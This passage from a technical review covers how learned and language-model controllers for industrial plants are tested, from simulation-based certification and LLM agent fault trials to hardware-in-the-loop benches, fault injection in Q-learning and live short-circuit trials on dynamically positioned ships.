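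Jang and colleagues calculate the margin from 500 other policies, whose safety they measured in simulation under fresh conditions from the contract. They can't reuse the conditions from the search because those over-represent troublesome ones. A safe policy gets an error score of 0. An unsafe policy gets 1 minus the failure probability the network predicted for it, so one with a predicted probability of 2% scores 0.98. The margin is the 50th-largest of the 500 scores. The method therefore can't deploy any policy if 50 or more of the 500 were unsafe and had predicted failure probabilities below 95%.

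The main result is the false-go rate, the share of deployed policies that turn out to be unsafe. Averaged over the paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, DEPLOY-RL's rate was 4.4%, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method and 29.4% for policies trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and deployed without certification. On the Tennessee Eastman process alone, DEPLOY-RL's rate was 5.1%. DEPLOY-RL gave a definite yes or no for 88.6% of policies. The paper calls this figure coverage, but it is unrelated to fault coverage.

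The method's mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the measured 4.4%. It limits the probability that any policy considered for deployment is both deployed and unsafe to 10%. If the method deployed half of the policies considered, a fifth of those deployed could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the new policy comes from the same source as the 500, which Jang and colleagues trained from 18 combinations of settings with 28 random seeds. A supplier who trains twenty policies and submits the best one violates this assumption, and the paper lists selection bias as a violation.

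The conditions also have to match the contract. When they differed from it by 10%, the false-go rate rose to 7.2%. At 30%, it reached 19.4%, or 9.2% with regular recalibration. Moving the method from one plant to the other without retraining gave a false-go rate of 12–15%.

The search's 150 runs are also only a small part of the simulation required. According to the paper, at least 500 contract conditions per policy are enough to keep measurement noise small. For 500 calibration policies, that comes to 250,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a paper machine.

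### Language-model agents in a failing plant

Vyas and Mercangöz tested complete agents on 20 fault scenarios. Ten had a single fault each. Four of these were pump trips, and the other six were a restricted reactor outlet, a degrading hydrogen vent, a heater stuck at full output, a misreading pressure sensor, a loss of condenser cooling, and a leak in the reflux drum, which collects condensed liquid from the top of the distillation column. The remaining ten scenarios combined two or three of these faults. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

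To decide how long each fault should last, they first ran the scenario with no agent and left the fault in place. If the plant stopped, they set the fault in the test to end ten minutes after the point at which it had stopped. An agent therefore has to keep the plant running until the fault disappears by itself. In the leak scenario, the drum leaks from minute 10 to about minute 56, whereas a real leak would last until somebody repaired it.

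The study compared five ways of checking the agent's proposals. The simplest only confirms that the plant interface can execute the command. Another asks the same language model to judge the proposal. A third runs each proposal 30 minutes ahead in a digital twin, here a copy of the simulated plant. The other two use fixed rules from a framework called ADMIT, which require a complete record for each command, evidence from a trusted log of plant data, a named hazard, and compliance with operating procedures and the agent's authority. One version uses only these rules, and the other adds a 30-minute projection.

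The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. In the first row, the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault persisted. In the other rows, it acted mainly when a new alarm or pump failure appeared.

| Model | No further check | Model as judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
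| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

None of the four is a frontier model, so these results don't show how the strongest available models would do.

GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral had between five and eight stops with their proposals checked, down from 18 with no agent. In the lower rows, all three had seven stops without a further check. Most of the improvement therefore came from an agent that could start a standby pump, and the checks added little. The checks made more difference in the top row, where GPT-5 nano made decisions more often and so had more opportunities to interfere. The two GPT-5 nano rows also differ in how the system diagnosed faults and explained rejections, so the frequency of decisions may not fully explain the difference.

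With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, the rules cut the number of stops from 13 to 7. In the four single pump trips, the model issued no command without the rules, but with them it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Blocking bad commands can't explain that difference. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the form the model had to fill in, and the feedback on its errors, may have led it to a useful action, but they didn't test this separately.

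The language-model judge was the least convincing check. It raised the number of stops from 13 to 15 for Llama and from 9 to 11 for GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions, and made little or no difference elsewhere. The judge is the same model that made the proposal, so it may well make the same mistakes.

With only one run per combination, differences of one or two stops could be due to chance. The paper's financial results add little independent evidence. The plants without an agent lost $399,000 compared with fault-free operation, but $360,000 of that is an assumed charge of $20,000 for each of the 18 stops.

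### Actions that make a fault worse

In the drum-leak scenario, the leak drains 100 kmol an hour from the drum. The drum normally supplies 73 kmol an hour of product and returns 80 kmol an hour to the column as reflux. Even after the level controller shuts off the product flow, the drum has a net loss of about 27 kmol an hour if the other flows stay normal. With no agent, the plant stopped at about minute 46.

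GPT-5 nano, deciding every five minutes without a further check, lowered the level set point. The liquid in the drum was then above the set point, so the controller drew off more, and the plant stopped at about minute 23. The digital twin instead selected a lower production rate and a higher temperature at the top of the column. The higher temperature setting reduced the demand for reflux, which left more liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

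The same model caused a slower failure when the hydrogen vent lost capacity. Both without a further check and with the judge, it repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure set point. The plant got through the fault, but by then these changes had upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The drum ran low, and the plant stopped after the vent had recovered, at about minute 237 in one case and minute 246 in the other. A shorter test would have missed both shutdowns.

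More information didn't reliably prevent such mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz retested GPT-5 nano on six scenarios it had failed, this time giving it descriptions of the control loops, an operating manual or an account of the process dynamics. They also tried the somewhat larger GPT-5 mini. In several runs, both models kept proposing more reflux while the drum was emptying, even though they had the relevant level data.

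Four scenarios included a loss of condenser cooling. The fault cuts the condenser's effectiveness to a fifth. The cooling-water valve is normally about 60% open, so even opening it fully would let the condenser remove only about a third of the usual heat. Vyas and Mercangöz tested each available action on its own, including production cuts, temperature changes and emergency cooling. None kept the plant within its limits throughout the 30-minute projection. They didn't test combinations, so the plant might still be recoverable. If it isn't, the best action is an early, orderly shutdown or a call to a human, but the table counts an orderly shutdown the same as any other stop.

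Vyas and colleagues recommend replaying a set of recorded fault scenarios whenever the language model changes, and accepting the new version based on the decisions of the system that checks its proposals rather than on how similar its text is to the old version's. This is better than comparing texts, but those decisions can also be wrong, because a system that checks only evidence and procedure can approve an action that empties a drum. Where a simulator is available, the replay should also record whether the plant kept running.

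### Faults that the agent has to find

The agents in *OperAItor* rely on a statistical monitor to raise the alarm and a separate program to rank the likely causes. In the scenarios where the agents acted mainly on new alarms, this program used fixed rules. In 14 of the 20 scenarios, the cause it ranked first was a fault that was actually present, and in all 20 its top three included one.

*From Detection to Action* goes further and tells the agents what the fault is. Its first test plant is a simulated mixing unit with four connected tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. Across five types of fault, GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. GPT-4o-mini never left out equipment it needed, but it sometimes switched on equipment it shouldn't have. When the main pump was degraded, it chose a suitable plan but started that pump anyway, and recovered in only five of ten runs.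 When a sensor was faulty, it often chose the bypass although the normal route still worked. A test that only checked whether the agent had issued the necessary commands could easily miss these errors.

Finding the fault can be much harder. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) gave twelve language models the sensor readings of a simulated espresso machine with one of nine faults. Some of the models, such as Claude 5 Sonnet and GPT-5.4, were stronger than those in *OperAItor*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best first-guess accuracy, at 61.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 12.6% and 14.7%, barely above the 11% expected from random guessing.

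The models could guess for up to ten turns, and after each wrong guess they chose an action and a new reading. They usually found a failed heating element within one or two guesses, because the boiler stayed cold. Scale in the pipes took 4.2 guesses on average because it affects the coffee indirectly, by raising resistance, which reduces the flow and then the amount in the cup. On a real machine, a wrong guess could lead to a repair that makes matters worse.

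McCabe and colleagues also found that when a model's first answers varied a lot between repeated attempts at the same question, it needed 4.9 guesses on average to find the fault, compared with 2.5 when they varied little. A plant operator could therefore ask the agent the same question several times and hand control to the fallback controller if the answers disagree. However, the study covers diagnosis of a household appliance, and the models did not have to keep a plant running while they worked.

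The electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen reports on a trial at the Swedish research institute RISE in which several AI models monitored a timber dryer in a simulated sawmill. The models could both diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of them identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm went off.

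A slow drift is hard to detect because each new reading looks much like the last. The acetone plant's monitor caught the misreading pressure sensor quickly because the error appeared all at once, but it took eight and a half minutes to confirm the hydrogen vent's gradual loss of capacity. If a dryer has only one moisture sensor and no other measurement closely tracks the wood's moisture, there may be no conflicting signal to reveal the drift.

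Joakim Eriksson, who built the RISE simulator, said that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. RISE is working on adding context to plant data, such as where a sensor sits and which values are reasonable for the process. A temperature of 50 °C is normal in a timber dryer but could indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. The article doesn't name the models, give the number of runs or say whether the agents had a second measurement to compare with. The result could therefore reflect weak models, poor tools or a fault that nobody could have detected from the data. The trial is part of a project that, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, began in April 2026 and runs for three years.

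### What a simulator leaves out

The digital twin in *OperAItor* is an exact copy of the simulated plant, including the true state of every tank and the faults active at that moment. No real twin would have this advantage. Even if the diagnosis is wrong, the twin contains the right fault. Vyas and Mercangöz deliberately excluded plant-model mismatch, the difference between a simulator and the real plant, so that they could compare the checks without a further source of error. They name mismatch as a subject for future work.

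Even a small mismatch could matter for the leaking drum. Suppose a real twin estimates the leak at 90 kmol an hour when it is actually 100. With the product flow shut off, the twin would predict a loss of about 8 kmol over the next 30 minutes, but the drum would lose about 13. An agent may set the level no lower than 16 kmol, and the plant shuts down at 10.6. A 10% error in the leak estimate would therefore use up almost all of the margin between the lowest permitted set point and a shutdown.

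The simulated plant also leaves out some behavior of real equipment. It doesn't model flooding in the distillation column or detailed pump curves, which describe how a pump's flow falls as the pressure against it rises, so tests can't reveal problems that depend on either. Its chemistry is also partly invented, because isopropanol normally turns into acetone as a gas at much higher temperatures than in the simulation. The developers run 178 automated tests, which confirm that the equations balance and the software works as intended, but these don't show that a real plant would behave the same way.

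Pausing the simulated clock during each decision also hides how slow some of the agents are. Mistral 7B with the digital twin averaged 405 seconds per decision on the hardware used. If the reflux pump trips, the plant stops after 414 seconds, and the monitor needs part of that time to detect the trip. With the clock running, this agent would probably have started the standby pump too late. GPT-5 nano without a further check took about eight seconds and would have had plenty of time.

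Jang and colleagues compared their paper-machine simulator with held-out production data, and the simulator reproduced the spread of the measurements, their pattern over time and the response to step changes. This is good evidence that the simulator is accurate under conditions that occur in production, but weaker evidence for severe faults, which are presumably rare in those data. The false-go rate of 19.4% doesn't measure accuracy under severe faults either, because it comes from changing how often various conditions occur while leaving the simulated machine unchanged.

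Mismatch is especially hard to detect when the same model serves several purposes. If developers train a controller in a simulator, use a copy of that simulator to check its actions, and then test the whole system on it, an error in the model affects all three in the same way. For example, if the model overstates a condenser's cooling capacity, the controller learns to rely on capacity that the real condenser doesn't have, its actions pass the check, and the system passes the test. More runs in that simulator can't expose the error. Detecting it requires measurements from real equipment, such as those from the flight tests described later, where engineers could compare predicted and actual behaviour after an induced failure.

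## Bench tests with the real control hardware

The control computer is usually the first real equipment added to the tests, because engineers can test it before the rest of the plant exists. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, this computer runs its own software with its own settings, while a simulator stands in for the pumps, valves and sensors. The car, aircraft and space industries used the method first. *Hardware-in-the-loop testing of marine control systems* (Skjetne and Egeland, 2006) proposed it for certifying ship control systems. Much has since been published about its use on ships and offshore rigs, almost all of it concerning conventional controllers.

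### One test, step by step

In the earlier cooling plant example, a supply sensor drifts until it reads 3 °C low. The real sensor reports the temperature as an electric current. If 4 milliamps (mA) stands for 0 °C and 20 mA for 50 °C, water at 20 °C produces 10.4 mA.

The testers wire the controller's input and output terminals to the simulator instead of the plant. The simulator reads the controller's valve command, calculates the resulting water temperature, and sends back the matching current. It must do this in real time because the controller runs at its normal speed. Skjetne and Egeland recommend that the signal delay and the simulator's time step each stay below a tenth of the controller's sampling interval. For a controller that reads its inputs once a second, both limits are 0.1 seconds.

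The testers first record a run without faults, called the golden run. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes this procedure on a bench with a real car control unit. After the golden run, the testers inject a fault, such as a wrongly scaled speed signal, and record how the rest of the vehicle responds. In the cooling plant, the simulator would gradually lower the signal until water at 20 °C produced only 9.44 mA, the current for 17 °C. The recording would show whether the simulated water stays below 25 °C and when the alarm sounds.

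One golden run is enough for a fixed policy, but testers need several for a language-model agent so they can see how much the recordings vary without a fault.

Skjetne and Egeland call a function testable if a tester can trigger it through the controller's inputs and see the result in its outputs. DNV's *HIL testing* notes that testers need a functional description of the system but not the supplier's code. With a conventional controller, engineers can look up what should trigger the switch to a standby sensor. A learned controller's functional description may contain little more than the training objective, so testers can see what the controller does but may not know which inputs would cause its worst behaviour.

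### What the hardware adds and what stays simulated

A pure simulation normally gives the controller a temperature of 20 °C as a number. On the bench, the controller has to calculate the temperature from a 10.4 mA signal, and the result can be wrong. If a technician has mistakenly configured the input for a sensor with a range of 0 to 100 °C, the controller reads 40 °C. Simulating the policy alone would never reveal this mistake.

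The bench also shows what happens to a bad signal before it reaches the controller's software. A broken wire drops the current to zero, which an input card can recognise as a fault because the lowest valid value is 4 mA. A signal frozen at 10.4 mA looks valid. Skjetne and Egeland describe three places where a system may catch a bad signal: the sensor's own self-check, the receiving input card, and software that compares the signal with a model or with other sensors. The bench tests the actual input card and software, but the sensor's self-check is simulated unless the testers also connect a real sensor. When the input card detects a fault, it may pass on the last good value with a warning flag, but a policy trained only on temperatures will not use the flag.

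A bench test also includes real delays, because the bench keeps running while a language-model agent makes its decision. For a hosted model, the delay is realistic only if requests go through the gateways and network connection that the plant will use.

The drawback is that testers can do little to speed up a test tied to real hardware (Korn 2013, *In the Loop*). On a single bench, the 59 clean tests in the earlier table would therefore take the full eleven days.

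The plant is still simulated, so plant-model mismatch remains. Skjetne and Egeland recommend that the simulator report when any part of its model leaves its valid range. This is particularly useful when testing severe faults, which tend to push a model out of that range.

Korn, an engineer at the American Bureau of Shipping, considers it nearly impossible in practice to test the actual software on the installed hardware, because the equipment may be spread across a ship or in use. Many testers therefore use supposedly identical hardware in a laboratory, but Korn warns that nobody fully understands or can quantify how much the remaining differences matter.

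### Factory acceptance tests

A factory acceptance test is a good time for this work, because the supplier has finished the control system but not yet shipped it. Skjetne and Egeland note that many of the usual checks, such as going through the display menus, don't need a simulated plant. They want the long series of fault tests run at the factory or the dock, since time is scarcer during sea trials.

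Maslin's *Testing subsea BOPs to the limit* describes a series of these tests for a blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that seals an oil well in an emergency. Its controller can also start an emergency disconnect, which releases the rig from the well. Disconnecting by mistake is expensive. gCaptain reports that in 2012 a deepwater rig disconnected while an electrician was looking for a network error on the control panel.

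The testing company, Marine Cybernetics, built its simulator from the manufacturer's piping diagrams, electrical schematics and signal lists. It then connected the simulator to the real control system at the manufacturer's site in Houston. Getting every function to work with the simulator took five days, and the first phase of testing took ten. Most of the tests injected failures, including false sensor signals, mechanical breakdowns and losses of power or communication. The manufacturer had already finished its own internal tests.

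DNV, a classification society (an organisation that sets technical rules for ships and certifies them), later bought the company. According to DNV's *HIL Testing for Offshore Systems*, the service has tested more than 500 control systems and found more than 14,000 issues, or about 28 per system. DNV sells these tests and doesn't break the total down by severity, so many of the issues could be minor. Still, an average that high makes it unlikely that suppliers' own checks find nearly everything.

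The testers still have to think of the right faults. Korn describes a ship preparing to leave port whose crew couldn't transfer propulsion control to the bridge. Contacts in two neighbouring pushbuttons had closed at the same time, which the control logic didn't allow for. The crew could see nothing wrong, and the control system couldn't identify the error. A bench test could have reproduced this fault in seconds if the testers had thought to include it.

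### Real-time simulators for power systems

Testing with electrical faults requires a faster simulator, because a protection relay measures currents and voltages and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, often within a fraction of a second. A real-time digital simulator calculates these currents and voltages fast enough to feed them to the relay as they would occur. Forsyth, of the manufacturer RTDS Technologies, says this is the advantage over off-line programs, which can't run in a closed loop with the physical controls.

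Gubba Ravikumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing of Electrical Protection and Control Systems*, report on an oil field with a 1-gigawatt power system. They built a model from equipment data sheets, checked its responses against those the manufacturers expected, and used it to work out the controllers' settings. They then connected replicas of the field's control panels and ran more than 100 tests, many of them during factory acceptance. The tests simulated events such as the loss of a generator, the loss of the connection to the public grid, and short circuits.

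When the team simulated a short circuit at the main substation, the system recovered if the fault lasted 170 milliseconds. At 180 milliseconds, two large motors fell out of step with the grid. The protection therefore has to detect and clear the fault within 170 milliseconds, including all communication delays. A simulation that ignored 10 milliseconds of network delay would give the wrong result.

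Based on the tests, the team also recommended different low-frequency settings for some relays, so that they would work better with the central system that disconnects loads in an emergency. But the team had calculated the settings with the same model it used to test them, so an error in the model might go unnoticed. The comparison with manufacturers' data reduces this risk more for individual generators than for the whole network.

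### Wrong settings and wrong wiring

Ship power systems provide some evidence of what bench tests are likely to miss. In a live test, engineers deliberately cause a short circuit on the ship's own switchboard. An engineer from DNV GL (now DNV) writes in Marine Link's *DPS & Closing the Door on Unnecessary Risk* (2016) that power systems fail these live tests mainly because of errors in construction and in the settings of relays and controllers. The article gives no counts, so this is one specialist's summary of experience, but it suggests that sound designs often fail because they were built or configured incorrectly.

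Data from land-based grids also suggest that settings matter. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) covers protection systems in the western North American grid that acted wrongly or failed to act. Incorrect settings caused 41% of these cases, and relay failures or malfunctions caused 14%. These figures describe errors in service rather than failed tests, and a land grid differs from a ship. But if wrong settings cause about three times as many errors as broken relays, testing a relay with default settings leaves out the most common problem.

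A bench test with the real settings can catch some of these errors early. For a learned controller, the settings include the scaling of every input, the order in which the inputs reach the network, the limits on its outputs, and the version of the trained weights. Someone also has to check that the same files are later installed in the plant. If a technician adjusts a limit during commissioning, the plant will run with a configuration that the bench test did not cover.

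Installation errors appear only on site. Suppose an electrician swaps the cables of two temperature sensors in the cooling plant. Marine Cybernetics built its simulator from drawings, and a cooling-plant simulator built the same way would have both sensors in the right place. The controller would pass every test and then receive swapped readings on its first day in operation. A learned controller might still run the plant tolerably well, which would make the error harder to notice.

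Short schedules make both kinds of error more likely to go undetected. The grid-reliability organisation MRO warns that compressed construction schedules can contribute to protection errors when engineers don't validate the protection thoroughly. This is a reason to test as much as possible at the factory, but not to shorten the on-site checks, which are the only ones that include the installed wiring.

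### Hardware faults in a learned policy

In the tests so far, the faults are outside the controller's processor. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, induced faults inside it. They ran several versions of Q-learning, a common type of reinforcement learning, on a real microcontroller, while a separate computer simulated most of the tasks. Q-learning estimates how good each action is in each situation. The simplest version stores these estimates in a table and updates one entry after every action:

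new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × highest value in the next situation).

Here α is the learning rate, and γ is the weight given to future rewards. In one task, the controller kept learning while it ran the traffic lights at a simulated junction. Its table had 512 entries, and α was 0.1. If a fault leaves an ordinary wrong number in the table, each later update of that entry keeps only 90% of the error, so about 1% remains after 44 updates. An infinite value never shrinks, and it spreads to other entries because any situation that leads to the damaged entry is updated using the infinite number as the "highest value".

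Slooff and colleagues stopped inducing faults once the table contained one infinite value. The total waiting time of the vehicles rose from about 133 to about 19,500 seconds, roughly 148 times as much. The controller didn't recover in 100 episodes of 4,000 decisions each, although only about 20 of the table's 512 entries ended up corrupted. It kept issuing valid commands, so a check that it was still running would not have detected the failure.

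The deep version replaces the table with a neural network, here a tiny one with 340 weights that navigated a 16-square grid. The researchers induced faults during single training steps at three stages of training. In the worst case at each stage, all 340 weights became invalid numbers. With learning switched off, faults sometimes changed the chosen action but did not change the weights. In searches across the whole calculation, faults changed the action in 454 of 103,437 trials. A fixed policy therefore seems less exposed to lasting damage of this kind, though a memory fault could still alter its stored weights.

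As a countermeasure, the researchers kept three copies of the traffic controller's table and took a majority vote after each update. In 200 attempts to corrupt an update, the device halted 128 times and the vote corrected the fault the other 72 times. A plant that detects the halt and switches to a working fallback controller is much better off than one that keeps running a corrupted policy. Testers can check the detection and switchover on the bench by stopping the controller at awkward moments.

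The vote doesn't protect anything the three copies share. If the reward is wrong, all three learn the same wrong value, and the vote accepts it. Korn describes the same weakness in ordinary backup processors, which fail together if they run the same defective software. A version of Q-learning designed for uncertain environments didn't help against the hardware faults, so training a policy to cope with noisy sensors doesn't remove the need to protect its memory.

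These results show what a hardware fault can do to a learned policy, but not how often such effects would occur. The researchers searched for effective faults and timed them with a signal from their own software. They used one type of microcontroller, without a physical plant.

*FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench for self-driving cars that injects faults both inside and outside the computer. The bench delays sensor data, shifts the assumed position and angle of sensors, and introduces errors into the processors' calculations. If data arrive too late for the learned perception model to use, the system treats them as missing. A plant controller could go through much the same tests, with late temperature readings instead of late camera images.

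### Pilot plants and the problem of scale

A pilot plant is a small working version of an industrial process. It is a step between the bench and the full plant, where testers can jam a real valve or stop a real pump and a mistake does less damage than at full scale. Laboratory test beds serve the same purpose for other equipment. A 2017 article in IEEE Electrification Magazine describes a small ship power system with real generators, motors and a 45-kilowatt-hour battery for trying out new control methods. One reason to build such test beds, according to ABB's *Integrated Marine Systems Lab*, is that ship systems from different suppliers often don't run together until they are installed on board.

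Testers can also mix the two approaches by connecting real power equipment to a simulated grid. *Modeling of Asymmetrical Grid Faults for P-HIL Accuracy and Stability Analysis* finds that testers still need to model the grid fault correctly to judge how a real converter responds to it.

It is hard to find a published test of a learned controller on a pilot plant with induced faults. Companies may have run some without publishing them. Anyone planning such a test has to deal with scale, because a small plant can respond to the same fault quite differently. For a tank that loses heat through its walls, the time it takes to respond is roughly

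time constant = (mass × heat capacity) ÷ (heat-transfer coefficient × wall area).

If the full-size tank is ten times as large in every dimension, it holds 1,000 times the mass but has only 100 times the wall area, so a time constant of 20 minutes becomes 200. A controller that decides every five minutes can then make 40 decisions within one time constant instead of four, which makes many faults easier to handle.

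The same geometry can also make a fault worse. The large tank loses only a tenth as much heat per litre through its walls. If a reaction in the tank releases heat and the cooling fails, the pilot plant might settle at a harmless temperature while the full-size plant keeps heating up. Tests on the pilot plant can therefore underestimate the danger at full size.

Learned controllers are also difficult to test on a pilot plant because a policy trained for the full-size plant is fitted to that plant's flows and response times. The developers would have to rescale its inputs or retrain it, and if they retrain it, they are testing a different policy. They can still use the pilot plant to check whether the training method, the safeguards and the switch to the fallback controller work with real equipment.

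### What a bench can and cannot reproduce

The table assumes a hardware-in-the-loop bench with the real controller and settings, but with simulated sensors, valves and pumps.

| Fault or event | What the bench can reproduce | What it cannot reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | The false signal at the controller's terminals, and the response of the input card and software | How quickly the installed sensor will drift, and whether its self-check will notice |
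| Communication loss | Missing or late messages, and the controller's real time limits and restart | Interference, damaged cables and unusual traffic on the plant's own network |
| Stuck valve | A simulated valve that ignores commands, and the controller's attempts to compensate | How the real valve sticks, slips or leaks under pressure |
| Wiring error | An error the testers choose, such as two swapped signals | The errors the installers have actually made |
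| Equipment wear | Reduced capacity or slower movement, if the testers put it in the model | The actual condition of the plant's equipment, unless someone measures it |
| Operator reaction | Real operators responding to alarms on the real screens | Surprise, fatigue and competing tasks during an ordinary shift |

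## Failures induced on site in ships, power stations and data centres

Bench tests leave out installed wiring and worn equipment, so testing these means making working equipment fail on site. Several industries do this routinely, mostly on systems run by conventional controllers. This section focuses on the offshore industry's ships because the industry has argued about the practice for years, and much of the argument is public.

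### Ships that must not drift

A dynamically positioned (DP) ship holds its place without an anchor. A computer compares the ship's measured position with the target and adjusts electric thrusters, usually powered by several diesel generators. If a drillship loses its thrusters while connected to a well, it drifts, and the crew has to make an emergency disconnection. Marine Link's *DP Failures on Mobile Offshore Drilling Units* (2013) reports a US Coast Guard alert about two such cases. In both, the crew reconnected a faulty thruster after maintenance, and the electrical disturbance knocked out other thrusters that should have kept running.

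Ships in dynamic positioning (DP) classes 2 and 3 must hold position after any single fault of the kinds specified for their class, which for class 3 include fire and flooding. Designers therefore divide the generators and thrusters into groups, each with its own section of the switchboard, or bus. Breakers called bus-ties can join the sections. Closing them lets the ship run fewer engines, which saves fuel and reduces wear, but a short circuit in one section then pulls down the voltage in all of them. An electrical fault usually stays in one section when the bus-ties are open.

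According to the Coast Guard alert, separate sections make a ship more likely to lose some of its power but less likely to lose all of it. They don't protect against causes the sections share, such as contaminated fuel or the same software error in identical controllers.

### From the FMEA to the trials programme

The trials programme tests the predictions in the ship's FMEA. The table gives examples from current guidance for ships with closed bus-ties.

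| Failure | How testers induce it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| An engine gets too much fuel | Adjust the speed governor of one running generator | Protection isolates that generator or its section |
| A voltage regulator loses its measurement | Disconnect the voltage feedback | Protection identifies the faulty generator, and the healthy ones stay connected |
| Regulators lose the link they use to share load | Break the link | They switch automatically to a mode that needs no link |
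| A section blacks out | Cut its power | Its thrusters are ready again within 45 seconds |
| Short circuit on the main switchboard | Close a breaker onto a deliberate short circuit | Equipment outside the faulty section keeps running |

A ship that sometimes runs on two generators needs a separate fuel test in that configuration. A generator with too much fuel takes load from the others. In a severe case, it pushes them into reverse power, and their protection disconnects them although they are healthy. The faulty generator may then trip as well, and the ship loses electrical power. Some protection systems find the faulty generator by comparing it with the rest, but with only two running, the comparison shows that they differ but not which one is faulty.

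The way testers induce a failure also affects what they find. *TECHOP_GEN_01_(POWER PLANT COMMON CAUSE FAILURES)* (2012), from the Marine Technology Society (MTS), a professional body that writes guidance for DP ships, describes control systems that share a power supply. Designers accepted the shared supply because generators and thrusters hold their last setting when it is lost. Nobody had analysed or tested a sag in the supply voltage, which can trip every generator and thruster at once. A tester who pulls the fuse would miss this fault and record a pass, because pulling the fuse removes the supply completely.

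According to MTS, poor FMEAs often overlook failures of this kind, and some FMEA providers struggle with power systems in particular. The trials programme then has the same gaps, because it tests only the failures listed in the analysis. MTS wants the FMEA provider to design the overall test method and then confirm that the manufacturers' procedures still serve the original purpose.

The problem hasn't gone away. In *Marine DP Committee* (2025), minutes published by the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), a trade body, the proposed themes for the next conference include whether the FMEA process needs "fresh eyes". One of the committee's goals for 2026 is to deal with "bad actors" in digital trials evidence.

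### A live short circuit, step by step

One of the clearest public descriptions of a live short circuit comes from a company that sells an alternative to it, in OneStep Power's *Ride Through Testing Equivalence Study* (2022). Engineers bolt the three phases of the supply to each other and to ground, on the far side of an open circuit breaker. Usually only one or two of the ship's six or seven generators feed the fault. Someone then closes the breaker by remote control, and the rest takes a few seconds:

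1. The current jumps to its highest value within the first few cycles, and the voltage falls towards zero.
2. The voltage regulators try to restore the voltage by increasing the magnetising current in the generators.
3. The protection system detects the fault, and a breaker disconnects it. In one ABB test that OneStep Power cites, this took 250 milliseconds.
4. The voltage returns and overshoots, because the regulators are still pushing it up, and then settles.

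The voltage dip can open the contactors that supply cooling and oil pumps. The overshoot can trip the thrusters' electric drives, which have their own overvoltage protection. A test that produces only the dip therefore doesn't show whether the drives would keep running through the overshoot.

To check whether the bus-ties and generator breakers would act in the right order if the nearest breaker failed to open, testers have to delay or disable that breaker's protection. If they forget to restore the setting, the ship leaves the trial with a new fault. OneStep Power also recommends checking the insulation before and after the short circuit for partial discharges, small sparks that indicate a weak spot.

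To pass, the ship must hold position and its power system must ride through the fault. Under the Indian Register of Shipping's *Guidelines on Dynamic Positioning Systems with Closed Bus-Ties* (2025), riding through means that equipment outside the affected group keeps running after the fault clears, without a restart or operator action, and that the main contactors of motor starters stay closed throughout.

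Aspin Kemp & Associates' *AKA DP3 Short Circuit Test* reports that the Deepwater Conqueror, a class 3 ship with closed bus-ties, passed the test. All thrusters stayed in service, the ship held its position, and the recorded currents and voltages matched a mathematical model's predictions. Aspin Kemp, which supplied the power plant, gives no figures for how close the match was.

### From one test to many configurations

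Passing one short-circuit test is almost no statistical evidence that the system is reliable. By the formula in the second section, the failure probability could still be as high as 95%. The recordings from the test are much more useful, because engineers can compare them with a model of the ship's power system and then use the model for cases they haven't tested.

Even a simple ship has many such cases. With six generators and three bus-ties, there are 63 ways to have at least one generator running and eight ways to set the ties, which makes 504 combinations. Ten possible fault locations and three load levels raise this to 15,120 cases. The crew would never use most of the combinations, but testing even one in a hundred cases would require about 150 short circuits.

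The Coast Guard recommended live tests in 2013 partly to validate models. IMCA's *USCG Homeport Marine Safety Alert* (2013) relays its clarification that the tests should take place on the ship, not at the factory, and that a validated model would let later testing rely on analysis. Classification societies have agreed on a starting level of live testing, and DNV also uses the data to validate models that cover the full range of approved operating conditions.

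How widely a model can be trusted after matching one test is partly a matter of judgement. Suppose a model predicts that the voltage will dip to 10% and then overshoot to 118%, and the test gives 11% and 117%. This is good evidence that the model represents those generators and regulators correctly at that load. It is weaker evidence that the model is accurate for a ship running on four generators and a battery, where a regulator may hit a limit that it never reached in the test.

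A match between the model's prediction and the live test is evidence that the model is accurate if the engineers wrote the prediction down before the test. When they adjust the model afterwards to fit the result, they need a second live test to find out whether the adjusted model predicts accurately.

The fault tested on site may also not be the worst one. The Indian Register wants simulations of many fault locations, fault types and operating modes to identify the worst case. For the live test, engineers may then choose the most practical and least risky fault. This is sensible, but it means relying on the model for the faults with the most serious consequences.

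### The dispute over damage

Owners long resisted live short-circuit tests. According to DNV GL, as DNV was then called, the industry had discussed closed bus-ties for years without agreeing on whether such tests were necessary or whether they would damage ships not designed for them. DNV GL concluded that the tests were necessary and published design guidance meant to keep the risk of damage low. Its DP specialist Aleks Karlsen said that only testing gave sufficiently reliable data at the time, but that the requirements might change once calculation methods matured.

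DNV's *Closing the door on unnecessary risk* (December 2015) calls live testing "no longer a controversial option". It also acknowledges that the tests put a measured amount of stress on the power plant, and that testing every power level and configuration is impractical.

The best argument for live testing is that it has found real problems. MTS wrote in 2012 that the tests had revealed design flaws and commissioning errors that are hard to find in any other way, and DNV's later experience with construction and parameter errors supports this. Neither MTS nor DNV gives numbers, so it is hard to say how often a test finds a serious problem.

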